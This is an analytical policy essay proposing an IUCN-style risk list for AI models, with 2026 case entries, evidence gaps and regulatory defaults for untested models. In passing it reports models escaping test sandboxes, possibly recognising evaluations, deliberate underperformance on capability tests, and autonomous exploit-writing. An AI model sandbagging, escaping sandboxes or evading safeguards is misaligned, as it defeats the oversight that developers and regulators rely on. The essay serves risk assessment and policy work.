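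**Perplexity** measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probability *pᵢ* to the word or part of a word that actually comes next at position *i*, then over *n* positions:

perplexity = exp(−(1/*n*) × Σ ln *pᵢ*)

A model that always gave the correct next word a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8. Lower is better.

Perplexity became a controversial measure at the end of 2026. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and that they show they have adequate safeguards before passing each limit. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the proposed measure was perplexity, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

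Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Kaplan also warned that a limit based on perplexity would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trying tasks and being rewarded for success.

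This last objection seems strong. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at hacking without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so a developer could stay within the limit while its model became more dangerous. A poor perplexity score would therefore be weak evidence that a model on an AI list is safe.

Gaming may be less of a problem for a list than for an agreement between companies, because independent assessors could choose the test text and keep it secret. They could also calculate the perplexity of an open-weight model without the developer's help. They would have to use the same text for every model and adjust for differences in how models divide it into tokens. They could then look more closely at any obscure model with a very good score.

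Proxies are generally more useful for raising concern than for removing it. They could help an assessor raise the lower end of a model's plausible range. But the classifier wrongly cleared some species even though it had learned from thousands of examples, which is a reason not to rely on proxies for reassurance.

### Whether untested models are more dangerous than average

One argument that untested models are relatively safe is that testers have limited time and concentrate on the most capable models, so the models they skip are mostly smaller, older or less capable. As with deepwater sharks, the lack of data and the low risk would have the same cause.

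However, being behind the frontier is reassuring only while frontier models are not very dangerous. A model that matched GPT-6 Astra a year after Astra's release might be well behind the best models by then, but could still break into a hardened operating system.

The three main arguments on the other side are that people can download an open-weight model and train away its refusals, that small developers may have weaker safeguards, and that a developer that expects bad results has a motive not to test. The first two are good reasons to worry about an untested model, but they concern the risk that remains after safeguards, so they don't make a high tier more likely if the list grades capability. The third does, because it makes the absence of results evidence that the developer expected bad ones.

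A simple calculation shows how the two cases compete. Let *h* be the share of all models that belong in the high tier, *a* the share of those that go untested and *b* the share of all other models that go untested. The chance that an untested model belongs in the high tier is:

*ha* / (*ha* + (1 − *h*)*b*)

Suppose that 10% of models belong in the high tier. If testers concentrate on capable models, perhaps 20% of the high models and 90% of the others go untested, so only about 2% of untested models are high. If developers instead avoid tests they expect to go badly, perhaps 50% of the high models and 20% of the others go untested, so about 22% of untested models are high. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate that whether high models are more or less common among untested models than among all models depends on whether *a* is larger than *b*.

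My guess about the balance between *a* and *b* doesn't belong in a public list, but the balance probably differs between groups of developers. *b* is likely to be much larger than *a* for the thousands of small models that hobbyists publish. Testing is normal at the few companies that can build a frontier model, so a missing test there is more suspicious.

Data deficient models need a separate risk estimate from untested ones. Someone thought the data deficient models were worth testing, and some lack data because they recognised the tests or because the developer withheld the results. Both causes seem more likely with capable models. The reptile study estimated similar levels of risk for Data Deficient and unevaluated species, but on an AI list, data deficient models could easily be more dangerous than average and untested models less dangerous.

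The best way to settle the question would be to test a random sample of untested models with the list's standard elicitation budget. Models that developers volunteer, or that testers already find worrying, would be a biased sample, as reassessed species are. If none of 60 randomly chosen models belonged in the high tier, assessors could be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of all untested models did. They should sample models from small developers and frontier companies separately, and record why each model had gone untested.

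Assessors could start with open-weight models, which they can download without anyone's permission. To sample closed models at random, they would need developers to give access to whichever models were selected. If developers could refuse, the models they most wanted to hide would be missing from the sample.

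## What the list would look like for the models of 2026

Until assessors run their own tests, most entries on an AI list will depend on what developers publish. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, gives a recent count for nine leading companies. It covers one flagship model from each company and uses evidence collected up to 3 June 2026.

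### How many models have published results

| Evidence the institute found | Flagships, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry tests | 5 |
| Cyber tests tied to a risk assessment | 5 |
| Tests of AI research ability | 4 |
| Tests for deception or other misalignment | 5 |
| Testing by outsiders before release | 4 |
| A controlled trial of how much the flagship helps people do harm | 0 |
| An independent review of the developer's own evaluations | 0 |

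The five developers in the first two rows are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The institute found nothing from xAI on AI research, and xAI's misalignment tests covered only deception and sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Across the four domains of the illustrative AI list, the nine companies had published risk-related results for 19 of the 36 combinations of model and domain.

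Three Chinese models (DeepSeek V4, Z.ai's GLM-5 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Max) and one French model (Mistral Large 3) had no published results tied to a risk assessment. All five American companies, counting Google DeepMind with its parent, had published such results. The index doesn't sort models by whether their weights are public, but DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral are known for open-weight releases, which a developer cannot take back if someone later finds a danger.

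The count leaves out smaller models, derivatives and every company outside the nine. The institute chose the companies partly by their place on a public leaderboard, and leading companies probably test more than others. The share of all released models with published results is therefore probably well below five in nine.

A developer may also have results that it has not published. The Future of Life Institute warns that it is hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice. According to its index, for example, Z.ai released the same version of GLM-5 that had gone through the final round of safety evaluations, but published no details of them. Differences in law may explain part of the gap in disclosure between countries. California requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, while China has no binding national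 rule that explicitly covers frontier risks. Outsiders sometimes supply the missing results, as the Chinese traffic-light scheme's evaluators did when they tested several earlier Qwen models.

An AI list should state that "not evaluated" means nobody has reported a suitable result. The developer may still have run tests.

Published results can be hard to compare as well. The five developers reported their biology findings in five different ways:

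- OpenAI treated GPT-5.5 as High but below Critical.
- Google DeepMind placed Gemini 3.1 Pro below its alert threshold.
- Anthropic found it hard to be confident whether Claude Opus 4.7 had passed its lower threshold, and applied stronger safeguards anyway.
- Meta concluded that Muse Spark met its "high risk" threshold without safeguards, and that safeguards reduced the risk to "moderate or lower".
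- xAI gave scores for Grok 4.1 but assigned no level.

On a list that grades capability, an assessor would use Meta's finding for the model without safeguards. Grok 4.1 would take more work to grade, because the assessor would have to interpret its scores.

Outside testers seem to be getting more time than they used to. OpenAI and Google DeepMind told the institute that the longest continuous access they had given a tester before release was between two and three weeks. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues wrote that testers got days rather than weeks.

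The five entries below apply the procedure to real models. In cyber, the high tier starts at OpenAI's Critical level. In biology, it starts at Anthropic's threshold for new weapons, and in AI research, at Anthropic's threshold for automated research. Substantial abilities below these levels count as intermediate. For loss of control, the high tier covers models that could carry out catastrophic sabotage and might attempt it.

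### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public because of a leap in its hacking ability. Instead, the company gave it to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing so they could secure their own software. About 150 organisations received it, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly, while keeping Mythos restricted* (2026).

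**Mythos Preview would be rated high for cyber risk.** The Future of Life Institute reports that the model found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities across nearly every major operating system and browser. It also wrote working exploits without human guidance, in some cases for under $50 a run. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, a review of the public evidence published by Epoch AI, Ho (2026) found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of trend, but a less clear practical gain in finding them. That doubt is about how much Mythos Preview improved on what came before, so it matters more for tracking AI progress than for choosing a tier.

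Mythos Preview would be listed as **intermediate for biology**, mostly on evidence from related models. Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Opus 4.7 had reached its lower threshold. Mythos Preview did better than Opus 4.7 on both of Anthropic's tasks in modelling and designing biological sequences, so an assessor should presume that it reaches that threshold too. The high tier looks unlikely, because in June 2026 Anthropic judged that the later Mythos 5 was still below the threshold for new weapons, though it said this was much less clear than for earlier models.

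**AI research: intermediate.** Anthropic saw no sustained doubling in the speed of progress when it assessed Opus 4.7, but that doesn't rule out a doubling from Mythos Preview, which is more capable. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's November 2026 estimate that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9. By then Anthropic had newer and stronger models, so Mythos Preview probably had not doubled the pace by itself in April.

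**Loss of control would be listed as data deficient.** Anthropic tested for deliberate underperformance on dangerous-capability tests and for the ability to evade safeguards. It rated the overall alignment risk of Opus 4.7 "very low", but higher than for models before Mythos Preview. By September, it had raised its assessment to "low", citing greater uncertainty after companies disclosed incidents in cyber evaluations. These are judgements about the risk that remains with safeguards in place. METR doubts that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk, which is a good reason not to turn these judgements into a low tier for capability.

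An assessor would have to translate Anthropic's findings on any recent model into the list's categories. *Section 2*, an online summary of that part of the Mythos Preview system card, explains that Mythos Preview was the first model the company assessed under its February 2026 policy. The policy puts less emphasis on ruling capability thresholds in or out and more on assessing overall risk. This may suit a company deciding whether to release a model, but a list most needs yes-or-no findings about thresholds.

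The restriction would go in the entry's separate field for safeguards and would not change any of the tiers. That field would have needed an update in June, when Anthropic gave Glasswing partners Mythos 5 as an upgrade and released the same model to the public, with extra safeguards, as Fable 5. Within days, the US Commerce Department ordered Fable 5 suspended under an export-control directive that cited national security, according to the Future of Life Institute.

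### Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products built on the same model, so they would share one entry. Anyone can use Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards for cyber and biology. Organisations that do cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos 5.2, which has looser safeguards.

Mythos 5.2 belongs in the **high** tier for **cyber**. Mythos Preview belongs there too, and nothing suggests that its successors have lost its cyber abilities. Mythos 5.1, the previous version, had the strongest overall cyber abilities of any model Anthropic had released, and it substantially outperformed Claude Opus 5 on almost all the cyber tests that the company reported. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic found the new version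 better still at discovering vulnerabilities.

**Biology: high, with a plausible range of intermediate to high.** This is a harder call. Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed its threshold for new weapons. One exercise gave participants a task involving either rare earths or bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews system cards in detail, quotes these results:

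- Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5.
- 27 of the 32 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without it.
- No report so far had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.
- The model overestimated how new its ideas were and often cited research that was only loosely relevant.

The feasibility scores are the best evidence against the high tier, but the teams also reported significant problems with the products and tools they used, which Anthropic said were not necessarily due to the model's ability. Better tools might have produced better reports. Anthropic had also expressed some uncertainty about whether Mythos 5.1, the weaker model, was below the same threshold. If the high tier is still plausible, the list's rule is to choose the higher tier.

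Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that the model is below the threshold, and would presumably call this placement too cautious. But he also wants to know what result would have crossed the threshold. An outside assessor needs to know this too, since it is hard to say whether a score of 3 is far below a threshold when nobody has said which score would reach it.

**AI research** would be listed as high, with a plausible range of intermediate to high. Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for automated research. A model can reach that threshold if AI has probably helped double the pace of AI progress. Mowshowitz strongly disagrees with Anthropic's judgment, mainly because METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold speedup is so close to 2 and METR thought the true figure could be as high as 3.

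The estimate describes the combined effect of the AI that Anthropic was using, so an assessor can't attribute all of it to one model. Faster research at one company is also not quite the same as faster progress in AI. In September, METR's outside testing of Mythos 5.1 produced findings consistent with Anthropic's view that the risk from automated research was low. But METR's range includes 2, so the evidence does not exclude the high tier.

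**Loss of control** would be listed as data deficient. Anthropic again called the risk low, and Mowshowitz tentatively agreed. Kovacs reports that the model was less inclined than its predecessor to escape from sandboxes, the closed environments in which testers run it. This is encouraging, but it comes from controlled tests, which the model may have recognised. The tests also don't establish how bad the risk could be. A few escapes could mean that the model misunderstood its instructions, or that it would break out of a real system if it had a reason to.

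### GLM-5 and Mistral Large 3

GLM-5 is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Its entry depends on a single score, the 43.2% that Z.ai reported on CyberGym, a public benchmark that tests whether AI can find vulnerabilities in real open-source software. The Future of Life Institute records the score but does not count it towards risk assessment, because Z.ai did not present it as part of one.

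An assessor should still use it, especially since Anthropic's own cyber evaluations include CyberGym. Anthropic's version has 1,507 tasks. If Z.ai ran all of them, the 90% interval would be only about 41–45%, so chance is not the main source of uncertainty.

The bigger problem is that the score is weak evidence of how GLM-5 would perform in a real attack. Anthropic describes the benchmark's tasks as targeted vulnerability reproduction, which is easier than discovering an unknown flaw and using it to break into a defended network. The score is also only a minimum, since the institute found no account of how Z.ai had tried to bring out the model's full ability. Cyber is data deficient because GLM-5 could be a competent programming assistant that would fail in a real attack, or it could become much more dangerous with better tools.

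Z.ai's model is Not Evaluated for biology, AI research and loss of control. Z.ai told the institute that it had not commissioned any outside testing before release. Because the weights are public, someone else may have tested the model later, and results from a government institute could quickly replace any of these labels.

**Mistral Large 3 is not evaluated in any domain.** As of June 2026, the Future of Life Institute had found no published dangerous-capability results for it, no description of elicitation and no public mention of outside testing before release. Mistral did not answer the institute's survey, so there is no statement like Z.ai's about what the company had or had not done.

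The entry for Mistral Large 3 is the simplest of the five and the easiest to misread. Mistral came last in the index overall, but its rank reflects the company's safety practices and disclosures. It does not show that the model is good at hacking or biology.

### A model known only as Model 2

The main misalignment analysis in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covers Mythos 5 and a system called Model 2. The report also has a section on how it covers unreleased models, so Model 2 was presumably in use only inside the company at the time.

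For loss of control, Model 2 is data deficient for much the same reasons as Mythos Preview, including METR's doubts about Anthropic's assessment.

AI research is also data deficient, with the "results withheld" tag. METR found that Anthropic's mid-July models had plausibly crossed the early-warning threshold, but the finding covers the models as a group, and Anthropic redacted most of METR's best evidence about its research. An assessor with METR's access might be able to tell which model the evidence described.

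Biology and cyber would stay "Not Evaluated" until the list's assessor received results for this set of weights. The company may well have such results.

An unreleased model like Model 2 also needs a checksum. Anthropic may since have released Model 2 under a product name, and a list without checksums could then have two entries for the same weights, with different tiers.

### The five entries together

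| Entry | Biology | Cyber | AI research | Loss of control | Headline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Intermediate | High | Intermediate | Data deficient | Assessed high |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | High (intermediate to high) | High | High (intermediate to high) | Data deficient | Assessed high |
| GLM-5 | Not evaluated | Data deficient | Not evaluated | Not evaluated | Not evaluated |
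| Mistral Large 3 | Not evaluated | Not evaluated | Not evaluated | Not evaluated | Not evaluated |
| Model 2 | Not evaluated | Not evaluated | Data deficient | Data deficient | Not evaluated |

Three of the five headlines are "not evaluated" and none is "data deficient", although four of the models are data deficient in at least one domain. A clear danger in another domain outranks "data deficient" in the two Claude entries, and untested domains outrank it in the entries for GLM-5 and Model 2. If the list published only headlines, readers would not see that any model was data deficient.

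Of the 20 results by domain, nine are not evaluated, five are data deficient and six are in a tier, but none is in the low tier. Each model represents a different kind of case, so they are not a random sample, but the lack of low placements is probably not a coincidence. A low placement requires proof that further elicitation had stopped raising the score, and developers have little reason to produce that for a model they expect to be capable. A small, older model would have a better chance of a low placement.

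The two Claude entries look the most dangerous partly because Anthropic and outside testers have published so much about them. GLM-5 may be safer than Mythos 5.2, but the table gives no evidence of that for biology, where Mythos 5.2 has had an expert exercise and GLM-5 has no published result.

Careful assessors could disagree about several of these placements:

| Disputed placement | Another reasonable choice | Would the headline change? |
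|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.2, biology | Intermediate, because no report scored above 3 out of 10 | No |
| Mythos 5.2, AI research | Intermediate, because the best estimate is below 2 | No |
| Mythos 5.2, loss of control | Low, if the assessor accepts Anthropic's judgement | No |
| GLM-5, cyber | High, if a score of 43.2% rules out the low tier | Yes, to assessed high |
| Model 2, AI research | High, if METR's finding applies to this model | Yes, to assessed high |

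The arguments about Mythos 5.2 are the most public, but they would not change its headline tier, because its cyber results already make it high. The disagreements about GLM-5 and Model 2 matter most, since the evidence on those models is thinnest. GLM-5 could be listed as "not evaluated" or "assessed high", depending on how an assessor interprets one benchmark score. A proper set of cyber tests on its public weights would improve the list more than further argument about Mythos 5.2.

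The same uncertainty affects the institute's nine flagships. On the evidence it had in June, three to five of them would have "not evaluated" as their headline, depending on how the assessor read a few scores. DeepSeek V4, Qwen 3.5 Max and Mistral Large 3 would have that headline on any reading. GLM-5 would too, unless its cyber score counted as high. So would Grok 4.1, which had no published result for AI research, unless its biology or cyber scores put it above the low tier.

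## Deciding what rules apply to a data-deficient model

Labeling Mistral Large 3 "not evaluated" or "data deficient" would change nothing for it unless a law, a customer's contract or Mistral's own policy attached a consequence to the label. IUCN leaves the consequences of its categories to governments, but regulators and conservationists have tried or proposed at least four default rules for things whose danger nobody has measured.

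| Default | What happens while evidence is missing | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| No consequence | The product stays on sale | Older US law on existing chemicals |
| Assume high | The rules for dangerous cases apply until someone shows otherwise | A 2016 proposal for the Red List |
| No data, no market | Nobody may sell the product | The EU's chemicals law, REACH |
| Interim limits | The maker may sell under restrictions while it runs tests | US orders for new chemicals |

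### No consequence

The US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 let chemicals already on the market stay there untested. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could order a company to test one, but it first had to show that the chemical might pose an unreasonable risk, or that companies made a lot of it and many people were exposed. The Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group, called this a Catch-22, because EPA needed data on a chemical before it could demand data. Congress's audit office, GAO, found in 2005 that the law generally left EPA to obtain the data itself, which was slow and costly, and that EPA did not routinely assess existing chemicals.

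Three studies found large gaps in the public toxicity data on the most widely used chemicals, those that companies made or imported in amounts above a million pounds a year. *Toxic Ignorance* (Roe, Pease and colleagues, 1997) reports that the National Research Council concluded in 1984 that 78% of these chemicals lacked even minimal toxicity information. In its own sample of 100, 71% lacked the basic data needed to screen for health hazards. The sample was drawn from chemicals that regulators were already watching, so the share for all high-volume chemicals was probably higher. A 1998 EPA study, described in the agency's *Status and Future Directions of the High Production Volume Challenge Program*, found no public data on basic toxicity for 43% and a full set for only 7%. The three studies used different definitions, so they don't show a trend, but there is no sign that companies supplied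 the missing data without being prompted.

The 1984 report also suggests that testing rules affect how much evidence exists. The National Academies found that drugs and pesticides, which had the longest history of required testing, were the best tested. But only about 18% of drugs and their inactive ingredients had enough data for a complete health assessment, and none of the 40 industrial chemicals that the committees examined in detail had enough.

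In 1998 EPA asked companies to volunteer data on about 2,800 high-volume chemicals, and they agreed to cover more than 2,200. Of the existing studies they submitted, 59% had never been public, which means that companies already held much of the missing evidence. An AI regulator could likewise start by asking developers for results they already have, which costs far less than new tests. But in 2004 there were still 330 chemicals that no company had agreed to cover. Environmental Defense Fund's *High Hopes Low Marks* reported that the programme was more than two and a half years past its original deadline for final data, and that EPA had little power to speed companies up.

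Congress strengthened EPA's power to require tests in 2016. EPA can now use it whenever it needs new information for a risk evaluation, as the D.C. Circuit (2024) explains.

### Assume high

Parsons (2016), in *Why IUCN Should Replace “Data Deficient” Conservation Status*, proposed renaming the category "Assume Threatened". Anyone planning something that might harm such a species would have to show that it was not threatened. Conservation scientists currently carry most of the burden of proof. Parsons expected developers and officials to start paying for research, because only research could lift the restrictions.

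The main example was beaked whales, which dive for up to three hours and are very hard to count. At the time, 19 of the 21 listed species were Data Deficient, despite substantial evidence that naval sonar caused mass strandings. Under the proposal, a navy would have had to show that a species was not threatened before holding exercises in its waters.

IUCN kept the old category, so nobody knows whether the new one would have produced more research. Later reassessments show how the new category could have been wrong. The IUCN Cetacean Specialist Group's *35 Updated Cetacean Red List Assessments published in Nov 2018* (2018) moved two pilot whale species from Data Deficient to Least Concern and the false killer whale to Near Threatened. The group's *5 Updated Cetacean Red List Assessments Published in March 2019* moved two dolphin species to Least Concern, and its *2 updated cetacean red list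 assessments published in March 2021* moved the northern bottlenose whale to Near Threatened. These are only examples, and species that are easy to reassess may be safer than those that remain Data Deficient. The Data Deficient share of whales, dolphins and porpoises fell from 52% in Parsons's count to 32% by late 2018, so assessors made progress without the new name.

Claerhoudt discusses a similar proposal, which would automatically class Data Deficient species as Endangered or Critically Endangered until there are enough data. He concedes that this could further politicise the assessments. An AI list can avoid this problem by keeping the label and the rule separate. The entry would still read "data deficient", and a law or company policy would require such models to follow the rules for models rated high.

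Existing law sometimes does the reverse. Under the Convention on Migratory Species, governments can consider a Data Deficient species for the weaker of two levels of protection, but would consider it for the stronger one only in exceptional cases.

AI developers have already assumed high risk for some models. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. It had not established that the model needed them, but it could no longer clearly rule out the need, as it had been able to do for earlier models. In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology without definitive evidence that it could help a novice cause severe harm. Both companies were still able to release their products with the added safeguards, so the precaution burdened them much less than a ban would have.

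Developers have not always assumed the higher risk for later models. Anthropic again assumed that Claude Opus 4.7 had crossed the company's lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons, and OpenAI announced stronger safeguards for GPT-6 Astra while it was still unsure whether the model was Critical for cyber. But Anthropic did not treat Mythos 5.1 as having crossed its higher threshold, which covers new weapons, despite some uncertainty.

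Anthropic's written policy has also moved away from the default. The policy in force when it released Opus 4 required the company to act as though a model had crossed a threshold if it could not show otherwise. The 2026 policy puts less emphasis on ruling thresholds in or out. The treatment of Opus 4.7 suggests that Anthropic still follows the earlier rule in practice, at least for the lower threshold, but outsiders can rely on that less than on a published commitment.

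They cannot rely heavily on the commitments either. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that most developers use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and often don't make clear who has the final say. A company could therefore assume that risk is high when this requires little of it, but decide that the evidence is good enough when it would otherwise have to take a major step such as a pause.

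### No data, no market

REACH, the EU's main chemicals law, took effect in 2007. It requires companies to register the chemicals they make or import, with safety data, and they may not sell a chemical they have not registered. According to the European Commission's *Commission General Report on the operation of REACH* (2018), slow progress on older chemicals was one reason for the law. Only 20% of the about 100,000 older chemicals had enough public data for even a minimal screening.

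The rule produced a great deal of evidence. By December 2017 companies had filed 65,000 dossiers on about 17,000 substances and met the deadlines without major disruption to the market. The first two rounds of registration cost an estimated €2.3–2.6 billion, more than the €1.7 billion officials had expected. The Commission put the potential benefits for health and the environment at around €100 billion over 25 to 30 years. This projection is weaker evidence than the cost figures, but the benefits would still justify the costs if it were several times too high.

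The weak point was the quality of the dossiers. The Commission judged that companies were not complying sufficiently with the data requirements. Some had used alternatives to animal tests where these were not justified, and companies had little incentive to update a dossier after filing it. A July 2026 summary on EU Transition Pathways, an EU website for industry, reports that dossiers have improved but many substances are still waiting for a full evaluation.

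An AI version would face the same problem, because a developer that must submit test results to enter the market has a reason to spend little on the tests. A regulator would need to check the quality of the tests, and would probably need enough staff to do so before the model was obsolete. A slow evaluation of a chemical is still useful because the chemical can stay in use for decades, whereas a frontier model may have a successor within months.

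### Interim limits with a duty to test

Before 2016, EPA dropped 80% of new chemical cases from review and let those chemicals go to market. Since then, it has had to make a finding on every new chemical before a company can manufacture it. One possible finding, according to EPA's *Status of Pre-Manufacture Notices reviewed under Section 5*, is that there is not enough information for a reasoned evaluation of the chemical's effects, which is very close to "data deficient". When it makes this finding, EPA issues an order that limits how the company may make or use the chemical, and it can require tests.

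EPA's *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA* gives the outcomes from June 2016 to April 2025:

| Outcome | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed without restrictions | 777 | 34% |
| Allowed with restrictions, pending new data where applicable | 1,001 | 44% |
| Barred, or barred until the company supplied data | 23 | 1% |
| Withdrawn by the company | 466 | 21% |

The second row overstates how often EPA restricted chemicals because data were missing, since it also includes chemicals restricted because EPA had found a possible risk. Even so, the table shows that a regulator can demand a finding on every product and ban very few. A federal appeals court threw out nine of the 23 orders in the third row. Companies may have withdrawn some chemicals because of the process.

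The main drawback was delay. EPA is supposed to decide within 90 days, but from 2017 to 2022 it did so less than 10% of the time, according to GAO's *New Chemicals Program* (2025). GAO interviewed 19 manufacturers, and 16 reported delays. Six said the process gave existing chemicals an advantage over new ones. The sample was too small to represent the whole industry, but such an advantage is plausible, and it would be perverse if the new chemicals were safer.

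For AI, interim limits should therefore start automatically when a developer releases a data deficient model, without waiting for a regulator to draft an order. They should also cover models already on sale, or companies could avoid the limits by continuing to sell old, untested models. The limits would also have to bind other companies that host the model. EPA handles the equivalent problem by following an order with a rule requiring other manufacturers to notify it before they make or use the chemical in a different way.

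### When precaution is worth its cost

Let *p* be the probability that a data deficient model really belongs in the high tier, *C* the cost of precaution, and *L* the loss that precaution would prevent if the model does belong there. Precaution pays when:

*p* > *C* / *L*

Suppose stricter safeguards would cost $20 million, counting staff time, lost sales and the inconvenience to honest users whose requests the model refuses. If the model is dangerous, the safeguards would prevent an expected loss of $400 million, for example through a 0.4% chance of averting a $100 billion catastrophe. They are therefore worthwhile if the probability that the model is dangerous is above 20/400, or 5%. At a probability of 10%, they would prevent $40 million of harm on average, twice their cost.

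The two invented estimates for untested models, 2% and 22%, fall on either side of this threshold. *L* is even harder to estimate. If it were ten times larger, the threshold would be 0.5%, and if it were ten times smaller, 50%. People who disagree that much about the harm can't settle their argument with the formula, but they can use it to see what they disagree about. The formula also explains why cheap safeguards need so little evidence to justify them. If *C* fell to $2 million, precaution would be worth its cost at any probability above 0.5%.

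Testing first may be better than either choice. A perfect test would let the developer pay for safeguards only if the model was dangerous, at an average cost of 10% of $20 million, or $2 million. Without the test, the best choice costs $20 million, so the test is worth up to $18 million.

Real tests make mistakes. Suppose a test misses 30% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones:

- It flags the model 16% of the time (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.1). The probability of high danger is then about 44%, so the developer should add safeguards.
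- It clears the model 84% of the time. The probability of high danger is then 3.6%, below the threshold, so the developer can do without them.

The average cost is now $15.2 million, of which $3.2 million is for safeguards and $12 million is harm from dangerous models the test missed. The test is worth $4.8 million, about a quarter as much as a perfect one.

A test that missed half of the dangerous models would be worth nothing. After a clean result, the probability that the model is dangerous would still be 5.8%, so the developer would need the safeguards whatever the test found. This is a strong argument against accepting a token test in a plain chat window.

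### Why open weights change the answer

The calculation so far applies to a developer that must choose once. A company that runs its own model can release it, watch how people use it and add safeguards later. Suppose it would notice the danger after a tenth of the harm had occurred. If the model is dangerous, the delay causes $40 million in harm and the company still has to pay $20 million for safeguards. With a 10% probability of danger, the average cost is $6 million.

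A developer that has published its weights cannot do this. Safeguards added beforehand may not help much either, since users can train away a model's refusals. The dependable precaution is to withhold the weights, which also deprives researchers and small companies of a useful model. Suppose withholding them would cost $100 million and a perfect test would cost $5 million, including the delay.

| Choice | Average cost, closed model | Average cost, open-weight model |
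|---|---|---|
| Release without precaution | $6 million | $40 million |
| Test first, then decide | $7 million | $15 million |
| Take precautions without testing | $20 million | $100 million |

For the closed model, releasing it and watching is slightly cheaper than testing first. For the open one, testing first is by far the best choice, and withholding the weights without a test is the worst. The case for delaying the release of open weights until someone has run good tests is therefore strong, and the case for a permanent ban is much weaker. With the imperfect test described above, testing first would cost $33 million, which is still better than releasing without testing.

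The figure for the closed model depends on the company getting a warning. If the first sign of danger is a catastrophe, or if someone steals the weights, the company can't correct its mistake, and the closed model is in much the same position as the open one. A few small cyberattacks might well give warning of a large one, but it would be unwise to count on a warning before an attack with biological weapons.

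### What a developer gains by not testing

A developer does not bear all the harm its model might cause, so its best choice can differ from society's. Suppose a model would earn $100 million in its first year without restrictions and $80 million with the restrictions for models rated high. Testing costs $5 million and takes three months. Under "no data, no market", the developer earns nothing during those months. Under interim limits, it must finish testing in three months or stop selling.

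| Default | Does not test | Tests, and the result is low | Tests, and the result is high |
|---|---|---|---|
| No consequence | $100 million | $95 million | $80 million |
| Assume high | $80 million | $90 million | $75 million |
| No data, no market | $0 | $70 million | $55 million |
| Interim limits | $20 million | $90 million | $75 million |

If the rules attach no consequence to missing evidence, a developer does better by not testing, whatever it expects to find, unless it has other reasons to test. Several companies do test, presumably because they worry about lawsuits and their reputations and want to avoid disasters.

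If the rules assume an untested model is high-risk, a developer benefits from testing unless it is more than two-thirds sure of a high result. The developers with the most worrying models would therefore skip the tests. Their models would still follow the rules for high-risk models, but nobody would learn what those models can do, and one far above the high threshold would get no more protection than one just above it.

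The other two defaults make testing worthwhile whatever result the developer expects. Interim limits do so at a lower cost to the developer, who can sell under restrictions while the tests run. In this example, those sales are worth $20 million whatever the result. Interim limits therefore seem the best default for closed models, provided they are about as strict as the rules for the high tier, because weaker limits would give developers a reason to delay testing. For open-weight models, no limit can be enforced after release, so "no data, no market" is the better choice until the tests are done.

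A developer could still satisfy a duty to test by running a poor test and reporting an inconclusive result, much as some chemical companies filed weak dossiers. The duty should therefore specify the elicitation budget and the access that outside testers get. If good tests are still inconclusive, the restrictions should stay, but the developer shouldn't have to withdraw the model just because nobody yet knows how to test it.

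### What current AI laws require

None of the main AI laws has a category for a model whose tests were inconclusive. They differ mainly in whether they require tests.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and covers models they use only internally. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that a company can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, although it is unclear what would count as a violation. The law could help enforce a framework's commitment to assume high risk when tests are inconclusive, but it does not require companies to make that commitment, so a company that makes vaguer promises takes on less legal risk.

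**New York's RAISE Act** takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to a November 2026 article in The Paypers, a trade publication, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Incident reports come only after something has gone wrong, so they do little to supply missing evidence before a release.

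**Illinois's SB 315** also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster described it in July 2026 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An auditor could notice that a developer had skipped a test or relied on a weak one, which makes this the most promising of the three state laws for finding gaps. But a company may release several models between audits, and finding a gap does not by itself restrict the model.

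**The EU AI Act** goes further for models that it classifies as posing systemic risk. Developers must evaluate these models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must assess and reduce the risks. Failing to test such a model is itself a breach. The EU's AI Office can run its own evaluations and, if necessary, require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. This power is closer to interim limits than anything in the state laws.

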